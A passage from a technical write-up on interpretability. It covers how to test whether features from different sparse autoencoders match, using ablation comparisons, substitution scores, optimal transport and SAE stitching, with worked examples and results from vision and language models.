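Li added the permuted control after seeing the main results. The 1,536 permuted pairs in each setting come from only 128 features, so they are not independent trials. Even if we count each feature as one trial, there would be less than a 5% chance of zero passes if the true pass rate were above about 2.3%. The real matches of the same features passed 10.5% of the time at layer 6 and much more often elsewhere.

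This shows that the test can distinguish a real match from an arbitrary pair, but not how well it can distinguish a real match from a near miss, such as a feature for cats paired with a feature for small furry animals. Pairing each feature with its second-closest candidate in the other SAE would be a harder control.

The reordered and rescaled copies are used to check for the opposite mistake, where the test fails a pair of features that are the same. Li had required at least 95% of these pairs to pass, and all of them did.

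### Identical directions with different effects

The copies with exchanged encoders are the clearest evidence against relying on decoder cosine. Even the strictest threshold on decoder cosine would accept all these pairs. Li had set a limit of 5% on the share that could pass the output test, and none passed.

Suvorikova and colleagues derive a formula that helps to explain this. Suppose the later layers act as a fixed linear map, given by a matrix J, so that removing a contribution z d changes the output by −z Jd. Then

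causal similarity = activation similarity × cosine of Jd and Jd′

The activation similarity is the cosine between the two features' codes across tokens, E[zz′]/√(E[z²] E[z′²]), where E is the average. In the altered copies, d and d′ are identical, so the last factor is 1 and a pair needs an activation similarity of at least 0.87 to meet the 0.25 bound.

Exchanged encoders do not come close to that. If two features fire independently, each on a share p of tokens, their activation similarity is at most p. A typical feature fires on about 9% of tokens in the DINOv2 layer 6 SAEs and 2.5% in the half-width SAEs. With a similarity of 0.09, the lowest possible output error is 1 − 0.09², or about 0.99. This figure is only an estimate, because real later layers are not linear and features do not fire independently. But it is so far above the bound that it is unsurprising that every exchanged encoder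 fails.

But these copies are artificial. Li found that among trained pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71, fewer than 2% failed in any setting. In these SAEs, very similar decoder directions were usually good evidence of a match when the encoder directions were also similar. Most failures among strong matches came from pairs that were only moderately close.

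Shared labels are weaker evidence than close directions. Li named a feature after a COCO object category if that category covered at least half of the feature's activity, but over 90% of features got no name. Among failing pairs in which both features had a name, the names agreed in 12 of 12 pairs at SigLIP layer 11 and 17 of 18 in the half-width setting. These samples are tiny, but they show that two features can share a label even though ablating them has different effects.

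### A toy model with known features

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, used a small artificial model with known true features to look for matched SAE features that never fire. The study compares SAEs with the true features instead of with SAEs from other seeds, but it tests the same inference, that features with similar directions have similar functions. The model compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on the model's activations, matched each of the 22 true features to the SAE feature with the highest absolute cosine similarity, and then presented each true feature alone to see whether its match fired.

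In a deliberately poor TopK SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features never fired in 500 samples, so ablating them changed nothing. In a good SAE, 2 of the 22 never fired.

It is easy to read too much into the figure of 17, because most of these features were probably poor matches by direction too. Bal's abstract describes them as passing a cosine threshold of 0.90, but the detailed results name only one above it, at 0.92. Across three seeds, SAEs with the poor configuration recovered only 11% of the features at that threshold. Bal later retrained both SAEs with settings that make the results exactly repeatable. In the poor SAE, 18 of the 22 matches were then above 0.90, and 3 of those 18 never fired, while the good SAE again had 2.

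Those later failures had absolute cosines between 0.986 and 0.9998, and Bal traced the two in the good SAE to the sign of the match. The toy model stores some pairs of features as opposite directions. The SAE learned one feature for each such pair, and this feature fires for only one of the two. Because Bal ignored the sign of the cosine, the other true feature also counted as matched, even though its cosine was about −1. Signed cosines would have rejected both matches without any ablation. This is a good reason to avoid scores such as PW-MCC when comparing what features do across seeds.

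### What the vision results leave open

Li's pass rates come from one preprint on two vision encoders and may not carry over to language models. The SAEs in that preprint all use the L1 design. TopK SAEs depend more on the seed in experiments by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues, so they might pass less often. The language-model SAEs discussed earlier also have several times as many features, which would probably lower the pass rate.

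The small training set is another reason for caution. The 4,000 photographs yield about a million DINOv2 tokens, and each SAE trained on 82 million tokens in total, so it processed each one roughly 80 times. All five SAEs in a setting used the same photographs, and repeated training on so few images could make them agree on features they would not learn from a larger collection. The agreement also holds on photographs outside the training set, but a feature that the SAEs learned only because they shared that set could still fire on new images and pass this test.

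Pooling over images also hides some variation. The output error sums squared differences, so images on which the feature has a large effect dominate the total. A pair can pass overall even if removing one feature has a different effect from removing the other on many images where they fire weakly.

### Different directions with similar effects

Matching by decoder cosine can also make the opposite error and reject two features that point in different directions but affect the model alike. Suppose the later layers simply add the two entries of an activation vector. Removing either (1, 0) or (0, 1) then lowers the output by 1. The decoder cosine is 0, but if the two features have the same codes, their causal similarity under Suvorikova and colleagues' formula is 1. More generally, any part of a decoder direction that the later layers don't use can change without affecting the output.

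The last factor in the formula cannot exceed 1, so in the linear case the causal similarity is never greater than the activation similarity. Features with similar effects must therefore fire on similar tokens, though they can point in different directions.

Braun and colleagues trained a type of SAE in which this might be common. An ordinary SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, while their end-to-end SAE is trained to preserve the model's output. During training, the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation and the rest of the model runs on it. The loss is the difference between the resulting predicted probabilities and the original ones, plus the usual sparsity penalty. This loss does not constrain the part of a direction that has no effect on later layers. A third type of SAE adds a penalty for changing the activations of later layers.

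Braun and colleagues trained each type of SAE with two seeds at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, and compared each feature's decoder direction with the closest one from the other seed, using cosine similarity. The ordinary SAEs and the SAEs with the added penalty learned similar features under both seeds. The purely end-to-end SAEs learned quite different features, even though they preserved the model's predictions about as well as the ordinary SAEs with fewer than half as many active features per token. Braun and colleagues conclude that many different sets of end-to-end features can produce the same output by taking different paths through the later layers. This is supported by the later layers' activations, which were much further from their original values with the purely end-to-end SAEs than with the other two types.

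This equivalence is between whole dictionaries, and individual features may still lack equivalents. Two end-to-end SAEs could divide the same work between their features in different ways. If their features differed only in directions that the later layers ignore, matched features would still fire on the same tokens. Readers who examined the published SAEs found much less overlap in firing between seeds for the end-to-end type than for the others, and the encoder directions differed too. Most of these end-to-end features therefore probably have no single counterpart with the same effect. Only a comparison of fingerprints could settle the question, which Braun and colleagues did not do.

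Li's results for ordinary SAEs suggest that this kind of error is rare among the pairs that matching produces. A weak match has a decoder or encoder cosine of 0.7 or less. None of the 3,814 weak matches across the three settings passed the output test. In the development setting, 3 of 1,259 passed, and all three had both cosines above 0.6. Li's SAEs learn to reconstruct activations, which penalizes errors in every part of a direction, whether or not later layers use it. That may be why they show no sign of the freedom that end-to-end training allows.

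But this result covers only the partners that Hungarian matching chose. If a feature has a counterpart with a similar effect on the output but a different decoder direction, matching would probably assign it another partner, and the output test would not compare the two. Li's replacements built from several features also rarely improved on a weak match, but Li chose those features by their contributions at the SAE's layer, so that search could have missed the same counterparts.

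### Matching by fingerprint

Matching features by their effects from the start could find counterparts that point in different directions. This means ablating every feature in both SAEs, computing a similarity between every pair of fingerprints, and giving the Hungarian method these similarities instead of decoder cosines. Two SAEs of 6,144 features each would need 12,288 ablations over the whole set of inputs. Suvorikova and colleagues define a causal similarity that their matching method could use in this way, but their experiments match features by activation similarity, and they leave the statistics of causal matching to future work.

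Matching by fingerprint selects the pairs that agree best on the inputs used, which inflates their measured similarity. The same effect raises the decoder cosine of random dictionaries. Fingerprints contain millions of numbers, but chance similarity can still be high if their effective dimension is low, for example when a feature fires on only a few inputs or when later layers turn many different edits into similar output changes.

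If a feature for bridges fires on only three photographs in the matching set, and all three also happen to show boats, a feature for boats in the other SAE could have a similar fingerprint on them, and the matching might pair the two. On new photographs, some with bridges and no boats, their fingerprints would differ. Requiring each feature to fire on a minimum number of inputs makes such coincidences less likely, but with thousands of candidates some will remain.

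The remedy is to choose the pairs on one set of inputs and compute the output error for those same pairs on another. Permuted pairs are a fair null on the second set because it wasn't used to select the pairs, but they would be too lenient on the first. Li's main test did not have this problem because the matching used only the SAEs' weights.

The new inputs should also resemble those on which people will use the match. Suvorikova and colleagues compared five SAEs of a small story-writing model on stories about animals and then compared the same SAEs on stories about families. The overall mismatch in their activations was 2.6% greater on the family stories, for all ten pairs of SAEs. This small difference was not distinguishable from zero in three larger models with ten seeds each. But those tests involved two everyday topics, so a match that passes on street photographs still needs a separate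 test on medical scans before someone relies on it there.

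## Substituting a feature with its match

The ablation comparison removes two matched features separately and compares the effects. A substitution test instead replaces one feature's contribution with its match's, in the same place in the model, and measures how much the model's output changes. If the match is a good substitute, the output should hardly change.

### Scoring a substitution

As before, let h be the activations for one input, a the first feature's contributions to them and g the later layers. Let b be the match's contributions, which the second SAE computes from the same unedited h. The substitution score is

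S = Σ‖g(h − a + b) − g(h)‖² / Σ‖g(h − a) − g(h)‖²

where the sums run over the inputs. The top line is the change that remains after the swap, and the bottom line is the change from deleting the first feature and putting nothing in its place. A score of 0 means that the match is a perfect stand-in. A score of 1 means that the swap leaves the output as far from the original as deletion does. At 0.25, the remaining change is half the size of the change from deletion.

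The score can exceed 1. For example, if the later layers are linear and the match adds the exact opposite of the first feature's contribution, the swap has twice the effect of removing the feature, and the score is 4. Like the output error, the score depends on which feature comes first and should be computed only when the first feature's effect is above a minimum size.

Substitution is better suited to checking matches than to finding them, because each swap tests only one pair. Trying every pair from two SAEs with 6,144 features each would take 6,144², or about 38 million, runs over the inputs. Matching by fingerprint takes one ablation per feature.

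### Why the swap belongs in the original activation

The formula edits h itself. Some studies instead edit the SAE's reconstruction x̂ and run the later layers on the result. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) tests matches between layers this way. The edited activation is h − a + b − e, where e = h − x̂ is what the SAE fails to reconstruct. Even a perfect match, with b = a, changes the output because e is missing.

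The same error affects deletion, so it pushes good and bad matches towards the same score. Suppose the later layers are linear, deleting the first feature causes a change of squared size 1, and losing e causes a change of squared size 20 at right angles to the feature's effect. The scores would be:

| Replacement | In the original activation | In the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect match | 0 | 20/21 = 0.95 |
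| Nothing | 1 | 21/21 = 1 |
| Unrelated feature with an effect of the same size | 2 | 22/21 = 1.05 |

A ratio of 20 is plausible. If the active features in Li's SAEs each explained an equal share of the variance and their contributions were perpendicular, each feature would account for about 1.3% of the variance in the half-width DINOv2 SAEs and 0.16% in the layer 6 SAEs. The reconstruction error would then be about 4 to 65 times the squared size of the contribution being tested. The problem can be worse in language models. In one of Cao and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-2B, the edited reconstructions explained only 71% to 72% of the variance.

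A researcher who has to work with reconstructions can compare g(x̂ − a + b) with g(x̂) instead of with g(h). This cancels most of the error, but the later layers then run on activations that the model doesn't normally produce.

### When substitution and ablation agree

For a small edit v, the later layers are approximately linear:

g(h + v) ≈ g(h) + Jv

where the matrix J describes how the output responds to small changes at h. Ablating the first feature then changes the output by −Ja, and ablating its match changes it by −Jb. The difference between these effects is J(a − b). The swap changes the output by J(b − a), which has the same size and the opposite sign. Both tests divide by the squared size of the first ablation's effect, so

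output error ≈ substitution score ≈ Σ‖J(a − b)‖² / Σ‖Ja‖²

The two scores also agree when b = a (both are 0) and when b = 0 (both are 1), however curved g is. They can differ for any match in between.

If g(x) = x², h = 3, a = 1 and b = 0.5, the unedited output is 9. Ablating the first feature gives 2² = 4, a change of −5, and ablating its match gives 2.5² = 6.25, a change of −2.75. These changes differ by 2.25, so the output error is (2.25/5)² = 0.20. Replacing the first feature with its match gives (3 − 1 + 0.5)² = 6.25, which is 2.75 below the unedited output, so the substitution score is (2.75/5)² = 0.30. With a bound of 0.25, the pair passes the ablation comparison but fails the substitution test.

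Neither test is always stricter, as other values of h show:

| h | Output error | Substitution score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| −3 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 0.246 | 0.254 |

At h = −3 the results are reversed. At h = 30 the contributions are small compared with the activation, and both scores are close to the linear value of 0.5² = 0.25. That value lies exactly on the bound, so a little curvature is enough to separate the two results in this example. For most pairs, a difference of this size would not change the outcome.

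The disagreement can be much larger when later layers depend on two things being present at once. Suppose the output is the smaller of the activation's two entries, and h = (1, 1). The first feature contributes (1, 0) and its supposed match contributes (0, 1). Removing either lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the output error is 0. Replacing the first feature's contribution with its match's gives (0, 2), so the output is still 0. The substitution score is therefore 1, meaning that substituting the match is no better than removing the feature.

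Matching by decoder cosine would never pair these two features, because their directions are perpendicular. Matching by ablation fingerprint would pair them, so substitution is a valuable check on that method. Comparing ablation effects is the right test for someone who wants to repeat an ablation on a retrained SAE, while substitution is the right test for replacing a feature in an explanation of how the model works, because the match must then supply what the original supplied.

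### Choosing a baseline

A substitution score is easier to interpret next to the scores of partners that should be poor substitutes. When the later layers are nearly linear, the score follows the same formula as the output error, 1 + r² − 2rs, where r is the ratio of the two effects' sizes and s is the cosine between them. For an unrelated partner, s is close to zero, so the score is about 1 + r².

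| Replacement | Approximate score | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | 1 | Shows whether the match restores anything |
| Random partner | 1 + r², which varies widely | Shows whether the choice of partner matters |
| Unrelated partner of similar frequency and size | 2 | Separates a real match from similar activity levels |
| Second-best partner | Depends on the feature | Shows whether the match beats a near miss |

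Deletion is a harder baseline to beat than a random partner. A match that never fires replaces nothing, yet it scores exactly 1, which is better than most random partners. The random baseline also depends on which partners are drawn. A partner with a tenth of the first feature's effect scores about 1.01, and one with three times the effect scores about 10. A few large effects can dominate the average, so the median or the share of partners below the bound is more informative.

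A partner matched for frequency and size removes this variation. Gerasimov and colleagues faced a similar problem when they compared the importance of stable and unstable features in GPT-2. Stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so removing equal numbers would have made the stable group look more important. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, which gave the unstable group about 1.6 times as many firings. Removing the stable features still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. However, they adjusted only for frequency, and stable features also had more very strong activations, which may explain part of the difference.

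Comparing an ablation with a random control of the same size can change the conclusion. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo studied a version of the language model Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on mathematics. They used crosscoders, which are SAEs trained jointly on the activations of two models, to find features specific to one model. These features recurred across seeds, but in 100 paired comparisons, ablating them had no detectably more specific effect on the task than a random control of the same magnitude. A feature can therefore be reproducible without causing the behaviour researchers attribute to it.

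The second-best partner is meant to resemble the original feature closely, but ranking candidates by decoder cosine may not find one that does. In Lim and colleagues' Pythia-70M SAEs, the codes of second-best matches were almost uncorrelated with those of the original features. Such a partner would hardly ever fire on the same tokens as the original, so it would be no harder for the match to beat than a random feature. A more demanding test would use the feature whose codes correlate best with the original's, excluding the match. If that feature also scores well, the match is not the only possible substitute.

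### Measuring the output of a language model

Squared distance between logits gives implausible tokens the same weight as plausible ones, while KL divergence weights tokens by their probability. If the original model gives token i the probability pᵢ and the edited model gives it qᵢ, then

KL = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

KL divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Dividing the total KL divergence after the swap by the total after deletion gives another substitution score, where 0 and 1 mean the same as before. For small edits, KL divergence is approximately half the probability-weighted variance of the changes in the logits, so it grows with the square of the edit, as squared distance does. A bound of 0.25 therefore has a similar meaning on both scales.

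Next-token loss is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it can miss large changes in the other probabilities. Suppose a model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a swap changes them to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token comes next, the loss stays at 0.69, although the KL divergence is 0.19.

The change in loss can also be negative. A bad swap may make the correct token more likely in some places and less likely in others, so the average change can be close to zero. If the text followed the model's predicted probabilities, the expected rise in loss would equal the KL divergence. But the loss uses a single observed token at each position, so it is a noisier measure of how much the predictions changed.

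### Rare features and average loss

A bad match for a rare feature barely changes the loss averaged over a whole text. For example, Gerasimov and colleagues' stable features in GPT-2 fire on an average of 0.44% of tokens. If a bad match for a feature that fires this often raised the loss by 0.1 on each of those tokens and changed nothing else, the average loss would rise by only 0.00044.

Many features are much rarer. Cao and colleagues sampled Gemma-2-2B features that fired at least 30 times in 1.28 million tokens. If a feature fired on just 30 of those tokens, raising the loss by 1 on each would add about 0.00002 to the average loss, although the correct token's probability would fall by nearly two thirds each time.

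Replacing the whole dictionary at once doesn't solve the problem. Balagansky and colleagues did this in their layer-skipping test and scored the result by average loss. Common features that match well can outweigh thousands of rare ones that match badly, so a small change in loss is weak evidence about any particular pair.

Computing the substitution score separately for each feature avoids this dilution. Inputs on which neither feature fires add nothing to the numerator or denominator, so including more of them doesn't change the score.

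The test should include every input on which either feature fires. Using only the inputs on which the first feature fires saves computation but hides unwanted activity of the match on other inputs. Suppose a match agrees perfectly with the first feature wherever the first feature fires, but also fires equally strongly on nine times as many other inputs. The restricted score would be 0, while the full score would be 9 if the later layers are linear. In a language model, the test should also include the tokens that follow, because later layers can carry the effect of an edit forward.

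### Matching by optimal transport

Researchers can use substitution to evaluate matching methods as well as individual pairs. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders*, an anonymous 2026 paper under review at the journal TMLR, uses ablation effects and substitution tests to compare methods for matching features across seeds, including cosine similarity and optimal transport. They do not give its results.

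Optimal transport measures the distance between two distributions as the least total movement of weight needed to turn one into the other. Suppose one distribution has half its weight at 0 and half at 2, while another has all its weight at 1. Both have a mean of 1, but all the weight in the first must move one unit to match the second, so the distance is 1. This distance can therefore distinguish features whose distributions have the same mean.

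Cao and colleagues apply the idea to features from different layers of a language model:

1. For each feature, they find the 500 tokens on which it fires most strongly and weight them by its codes, scaled to add up to 1.
2. They represent each of these tokens by the model's activation vector at the target feature's layer. Features from both layers then become weighted sets of points in the same space.
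3. For each target feature, they keep the 25 candidates whose weighted averages are closest to its own.
4. They compute the transport distance to each of these candidates and choose the nearest.

Scaling the weights makes the distance independent of the codes' overall size, so rescaling a feature doesn't affect its match. Two SAEs trained on the same layer already share a space, so one could apply the method across seeds without changing layers in the second step.

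The optimal transport distance depends only on which tokens activate a feature and how strongly, not on what the feature adds to the activation. Two features with identical codes and opposite decoder directions would have a distance of zero, but substituting one for the other would score 4 if the later layers were linear. Optimal transport and decoder cosine therefore miss different kinds of false match, and substitution can detect both.

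Cao and colleagues tested 100 features in each of three layer pairings on GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. They compared optimal transport with decoder cosine, with SAE Match (the method of Balagansky and colleagues) and with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much one feature contributes to another. A language model described each feature from the tokens that activated it, then judged whether the two descriptions were similar. In a separate check, they replaced target features with their matches in the SAE's reconstruction and measured the average next-token loss. Each cell shows the share of pairs judged similar, followed by the loss:

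| Layers | Optimal transport | Decoder cosine | SAE Match | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2%, 3.775 | 66.2%, 3.774 | 55.6%, 3.776 | 8.6%, 3.785 |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2%, 3.806 | 20.0%, 3.810 | 22.2%, 3.800 | 10.6%, 3.955 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2%, 3.828 | 12.4%, 3.855 | 10.0%, 3.833 | 6.2%, 3.837 |
| Gemma, 12 and 13 | 58.6%, 2.74784 | 20.4%, 2.74774 | 17.2%, 2.74781 | 27.2%, 2.74804 |
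| Gemma, 12 and 25 | 33.6%, 2.74809 | 10.0%, 2.74813 | 6.6%, 2.74811 | 13.0%, 2.74820 |
| Gemma, 0 and 25 | 34.8%, 2.74866 | 8.4%, 2.74884 | 8.0%, 2.74874 | 11.6%, 2.74885 |

Optimal transport produced the most pairs with similar descriptions in every setting, and its advantage was large on Gemma. Its advantage on neighbouring GPT-2 layers is too small to be strong evidence that it works better there. The published intervals only measure variation between repeated judgments of the same 100 pairs, and a different sample of 100 could easily change a share near 68% by several percentage points.

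The test based on descriptions also favours optimal transport, because the descriptions come from the tokens on which the features fire. Optimal transport uses this same information to match features, whereas decoder cosine doesn't.

The loss figures hardly support the claim that Cao and colleagues' matches have similar functional roles, although they interpret both loss and explained variance as evidence for it. On Gemma, the methods' losses differ by at most 0.0003 in any setting, while the share of pairs with similar descriptions varies by a factor of three or more. Decoder cosine has the lowest loss for layers 12 and 13, where only 20% of its pairs were judged similar. The one large gap is on GPT-2 layers 5 and 11, where attribution patching raised the loss to 3.955. So average loss can reveal some very bad replacements, but it doesn't distinguish the other three methods from each other.

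The comparison also lacks three baselines needed to interpret these figures: the loss for the unedited reconstruction, for deleting the target features, and for replacing them with random partners. If deletion on Gemma also gave a loss of about 2.748, the test would not show that any of the matches worked. Adding these baselines would make the experiment much more useful, as would measuring KL divergence on the affected tokens.

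Another experiment by Cao and colleagues gives better evidence that optimal transport captures fine distinctions in when features fire. They ran Gemma-2-2B on all 100 sums of two single digits and recorded each feature's code at the equals sign. A feature that fires only when the first digit is 5, for example, would appear as a single line in a ten-by-ten grid of the sums. Volunteers who did not know which method had produced each match ranked the candidates for 100 features of one layer, and placed optimal transport's matches well above the others. This experiment still tests only when features fire, and a substitution score would show whether matched features also have the same effect on the model.

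### Stitching SAEs of different sizes

An earlier form of substitution moved features between SAEs of different sizes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call this SAE stitching, after experiments that insert layers from one neural network into another. They used it to test whether a larger SAE learns new features or only finer versions of the features in a smaller one. They studied eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two Gemma Scope SAEs.

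The first operation, insertion, adds one feature from the larger SAE to the smaller SAE and keeps all of the smaller SAE's own features. The reconstruction error should fall if the added feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, and rise if it duplicates information already there. For example, suppose the smaller SAE correctly reconstructs (3, 0) with one feature. Adding an exact copy of that feature changes the reconstruction to (6, 0) and raises the squared error from 0 to 9.

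Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues use decoder cosine to sort the features. They treat a feature of the larger SAE as new if its highest cosine with any feature of the smaller SAE is below a threshold. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post on the same work, checked this rule by inserting all 1,536 features of one GPT-2 SAE, one at a time, into the SAE with 768:

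| Highest decoder cosine | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.7 | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

Almost all features with a low cosine (96%) reduced the error, so a low cosine was a reliable sign of new information. A high cosine was a weaker sign of duplication, because 32% of those features also reduced the error. Some of them may add information by firing on tokens that their counterparts miss, even though their directions are similar.

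One new feature fires on the phrase "make sure". Its closest counterpart in the smaller SAE has a cosine similarity of only 0.35 with it and responds to words such as "suggest" and "note". On tokens where the "make sure" feature fires, average error is higher than elsewhere, by 0.29 in the larger SAE and 0.59 in the smaller one. Inserting all 657 low-cosine features into the smaller SAE lowered its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error is 18% lower than the smaller SAE's, so the new features alone provide roughly half of the improvement.

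Leask and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma, based on exploratory analysis. This is evidence that 0.7 doesn't suit every model. Bussmann and Leask describe the choice of threshold for GPT-2 as somewhat arbitrary.

The second operation, a swap, exchanges groups of features. Leask and colleagues link every pair of features whose cosine exceeds the threshold, then exchange whole linked groups. For example, three narrower features might replace one feature of the smaller SAE. Bussmann and Leask found that most swaps slightly increased the reconstruction error but reduced the number of active features. Leask and colleagues later reported that swaps improved reconstruction on average as they moved in stages from 768 features to 12,288. Both findings can hold because a few large improvements can outweigh many small losses, and the later paper covers more pairs of SAEs.

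Features can also interfere with one another when many are moved. Bussmann and Leask combined dictionaries by adding new features from SAEs of several sizes, and performance began to decline unless they retrained the decoder. The added features still shared directions, with cosines of up to 0.7, so together they overshot the activations. A pair that passes a substitution test on its own may therefore fail when researchers replace hundreds of features at once, so they should test the whole set together.

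Stitching counts a swap as an improvement if it lowers the reconstruction error, even if the new feature does something quite different from the old one, whereas a substitution test counts any change to the output against the match. Reconstruction error also weights every part of the activation equally, including parts that later layers don't use. It is a reasonable criterion for Leask and colleagues' question about what larger dictionaries add, but using it means that a successful stitch is not evidence that two features are the same.

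*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* later extended stitching to SAEs of different models. It transfers the weights of an SAE from a small language model to a larger one, and reports that starting from these weights can halve the compute needed to train the larger model's SAE. However, two SAEs trained from the same transferred weights would share an initialization and could match for that reason alone.

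## Choosing which pairs to test and what to report

Ablation and substitution tests rerun a model's later layers for every pair, which is slow for dictionaries with thousands of features. A faster comparison stops at the layer the SAEs read and measures how closely the two features' contributions agree there. In Li's vision encoders, this faster comparison predicted the result of the ablation comparison for about 99% of matched pairs. It also shows why a decoder cosine of 0.7 is too low for carrying an edit from one SAE to another.

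### The layer error

The layer error is the squared distance between two features' contributions, summed over tokens and divided by the squared size of the first feature's contributions. Let z and d be the first feature's code and decoder direction, and z′ and d′ those of its match. Both directions have length one, so on a single token

‖z′d′ − zd‖² = z² + z′² − 2zz′(d · d′)

Summing over tokens and dividing by Σz² gives

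layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c = d · d′ is the decoder cosine, ρ = Σzz′ / √(Σz² Σz′²) is the cosine of the two features' codes over tokens, and r = √(Σz′² / Σz²) is the ratio of the code sizes. This has the same form as the output error, with cρ in place of the cosine between the two effects. The layer error is close to zero only if the features point the same way, fire on the same tokens and fire about equally strongly.

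Suppose c = 0.95, ρ = 0.90 and r = 1. Both cosines look high, but the layer error is 2 − 2 × 0.855 = 0.29, which exceeds a bound of 0.25. No other size ratio would bring the error within the bound. The error is smallest when r = cρ, just as the output error is smallest when the ratio equals the cosine, and that minimum is 1 − c²ρ² = 0.27.

The product cρ must therefore be at least 0.866, the minimum cosine for passing at 0.25. Since neither cosine can exceed 1, each must also be at least 0.866.

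| Decoder cosine | Lowest possible layer error | Code cosine needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.51 | cannot pass |
| 0.80 | 0.36 | cannot pass |
| 0.90 | 0.19 | about 0.96 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | about 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | about 0.87 |

A pair with a cosine of 0.7, the customary threshold for a match, cannot pass at the layer, however well its codes agree. Many pairs that studies count as matches do pass, because their cosines are far above 0.7. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* reports a mean cosine of 0.886 between SAEs in which 93% of features matched. A pair with a cosine of 0.886 would pass at the layer only if its codes had a cosine of about 0.98.

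Suvorikova and colleagues prove that neither cosine constrains the other, even when both SAEs reconstruct every activation exactly, so a study has to measure both cosines.

A lower threshold may still be good enough for transferring labels. *Beyond SAEs* describes a language-model feature whose counterparts under two other seeds had decoder cosines of only 0.65 and 0.79. Those cosines imply layer errors of at least 0.58 and 0.38, so neither counterpart adds nearly the same vectors as the original. But the contexts that activated the feature most strongly showed the same pattern in all three runs, so a person would probably give all three versions the same label.

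### Two rules for predicting the ablation result

Li tested two rules that predict, without running the later layers, which pairs will pass the ablation comparison. The cosine rule predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine at least 0.71. Li fitted these thresholds on the development setting and then froze them. The layer rule predicts a pass if the layer error, measured on separate images, is at most 0.25.

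| | DINOv2 layer 6 | SigLIP layer 11 | DINOv2 layer 11, half width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | 304 | 1,057 | 1,790 |
| Cosine rule: all errors | 57 | 66 | 86 |
| Cosine rule: failing pairs accepted | 4 | 1 | 15 |
| Cosine rule: passing pairs rejected | 53 | 65 | 71 |
| Layer rule: all errors | 34 | 23 | 34 |
| Layer rule: failing pairs accepted | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Layer rule: passing pairs rejected | 24 | 13 | 23 |

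(The split of the layer rule's errors is calculated from Li's counts on a second set of images, for which the rule made the same predictions.)

Both rules misclassify only a few percent of pairs, partly because many pairs are easy to classify. At DINOv2 layer 6, a rule that rejected every pair would be right 88% of the time. Of the 304 pairs that passed the test at that layer, the cosine rule rejected 53, about one in six.

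Li added the layer rule after seeing the main results, so some of its advantage could come from hindsight. To check this, Li fitted the rule's threshold of 0.246 on the development setting and scored both rules on 500 fresh photographs. The layer rule made 42, 27 and 28 errors in the three settings, compared with 65, 56 and 81 for the cosine rule. On a second sample of 128 features from each SAE, the layer rule made 33, 32 and 38 errors and the cosine rule 58, 63 and 63. The advantage is therefore unlikely to depend on the particular images or features. But both checks reused the same trained SAEs, so they don't show how the rules would perform with new seeds, TopK SAEs or language models.

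Much of the layer rule's success seems to come from agreement between the codes. A rule based only on the code cosine made 41, 57 and 45 errors on the fresh photographs, while one based only on the size ratio made between 328 and 1,102. Setting the decoder cosine to 1 in the layer error reduced the errors at DINOv2 layer 6 from 42 to 33, but doubled them at SigLIP layer 11, from 27 to 54. All these pairs had already been matched by direction, which may explain why the decoder cosine sometimes adds little. The code cosine alone would be a poor test of pairs that a method such as optimal transport had matched by when their features fire.

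A better rule could improve only a little on the layer rule, because the ablation comparison is itself slightly noisy. When Li split the 500 scoring photographs into halves, 28, 41 and 46 pairs passed on one half and failed on the other, which is close to the layer rule's error counts.

Li had also planned a comparison to show that the ablation results contain information the two cosines lack. The results on the two halves had to agree with each other more often than the cosine rule agreed with them, by a set margin. Only DINOv2 layer 6 met this requirement, by a single pair out of 2,560, and no setting met it on the fresh photographs. For these encoders, then, the reason to run the full test is that rules that need less compute get some individual pairs wrong.

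### A pair that agrees at the layer and fails at the output

To find such pairs, Li looked for cases where the layer rule and the ablation comparison disagreed in the same direction on both halves of two image sets. Eight pairs qualified, and Li scored them again on 250 photographs that no earlier step had used. The two tests still clearly disagreed on one pair, from the half-width DINOv2 SAEs. Its layer error was 0.178, which passed comfortably, but its output error was 0.451. The other seven pairs were too close to the bound to settle with the new photographs.

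The linear approximation used for substitution explains how this can happen. The layer error is Σ‖a − b‖² / Σ‖a‖², which is the approximate output error without the matrix J. The two errors are close when the later layers scale a − b by about the same factor as a. For example, let a = (1, 0) and b = (1, 0.4), which gives a layer error of 0.16. If the later layers double the second entry and leave the first unchanged, the output error is 0.8² = 0.64. If they instead set the second entry to zero, the output error is 0.

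In Li's pair, the match's contributions and its effect on the output were both about 1.08 times as large as the first feature's. The formula for the error then implies a cosine of 0.92 between the two features' contributions but only 0.79 between their effects. So the two features differ in a direction to which the encoder's last layer is unusually sensitive. The final normalization added little to the error, which had already reached 0.408 before it.

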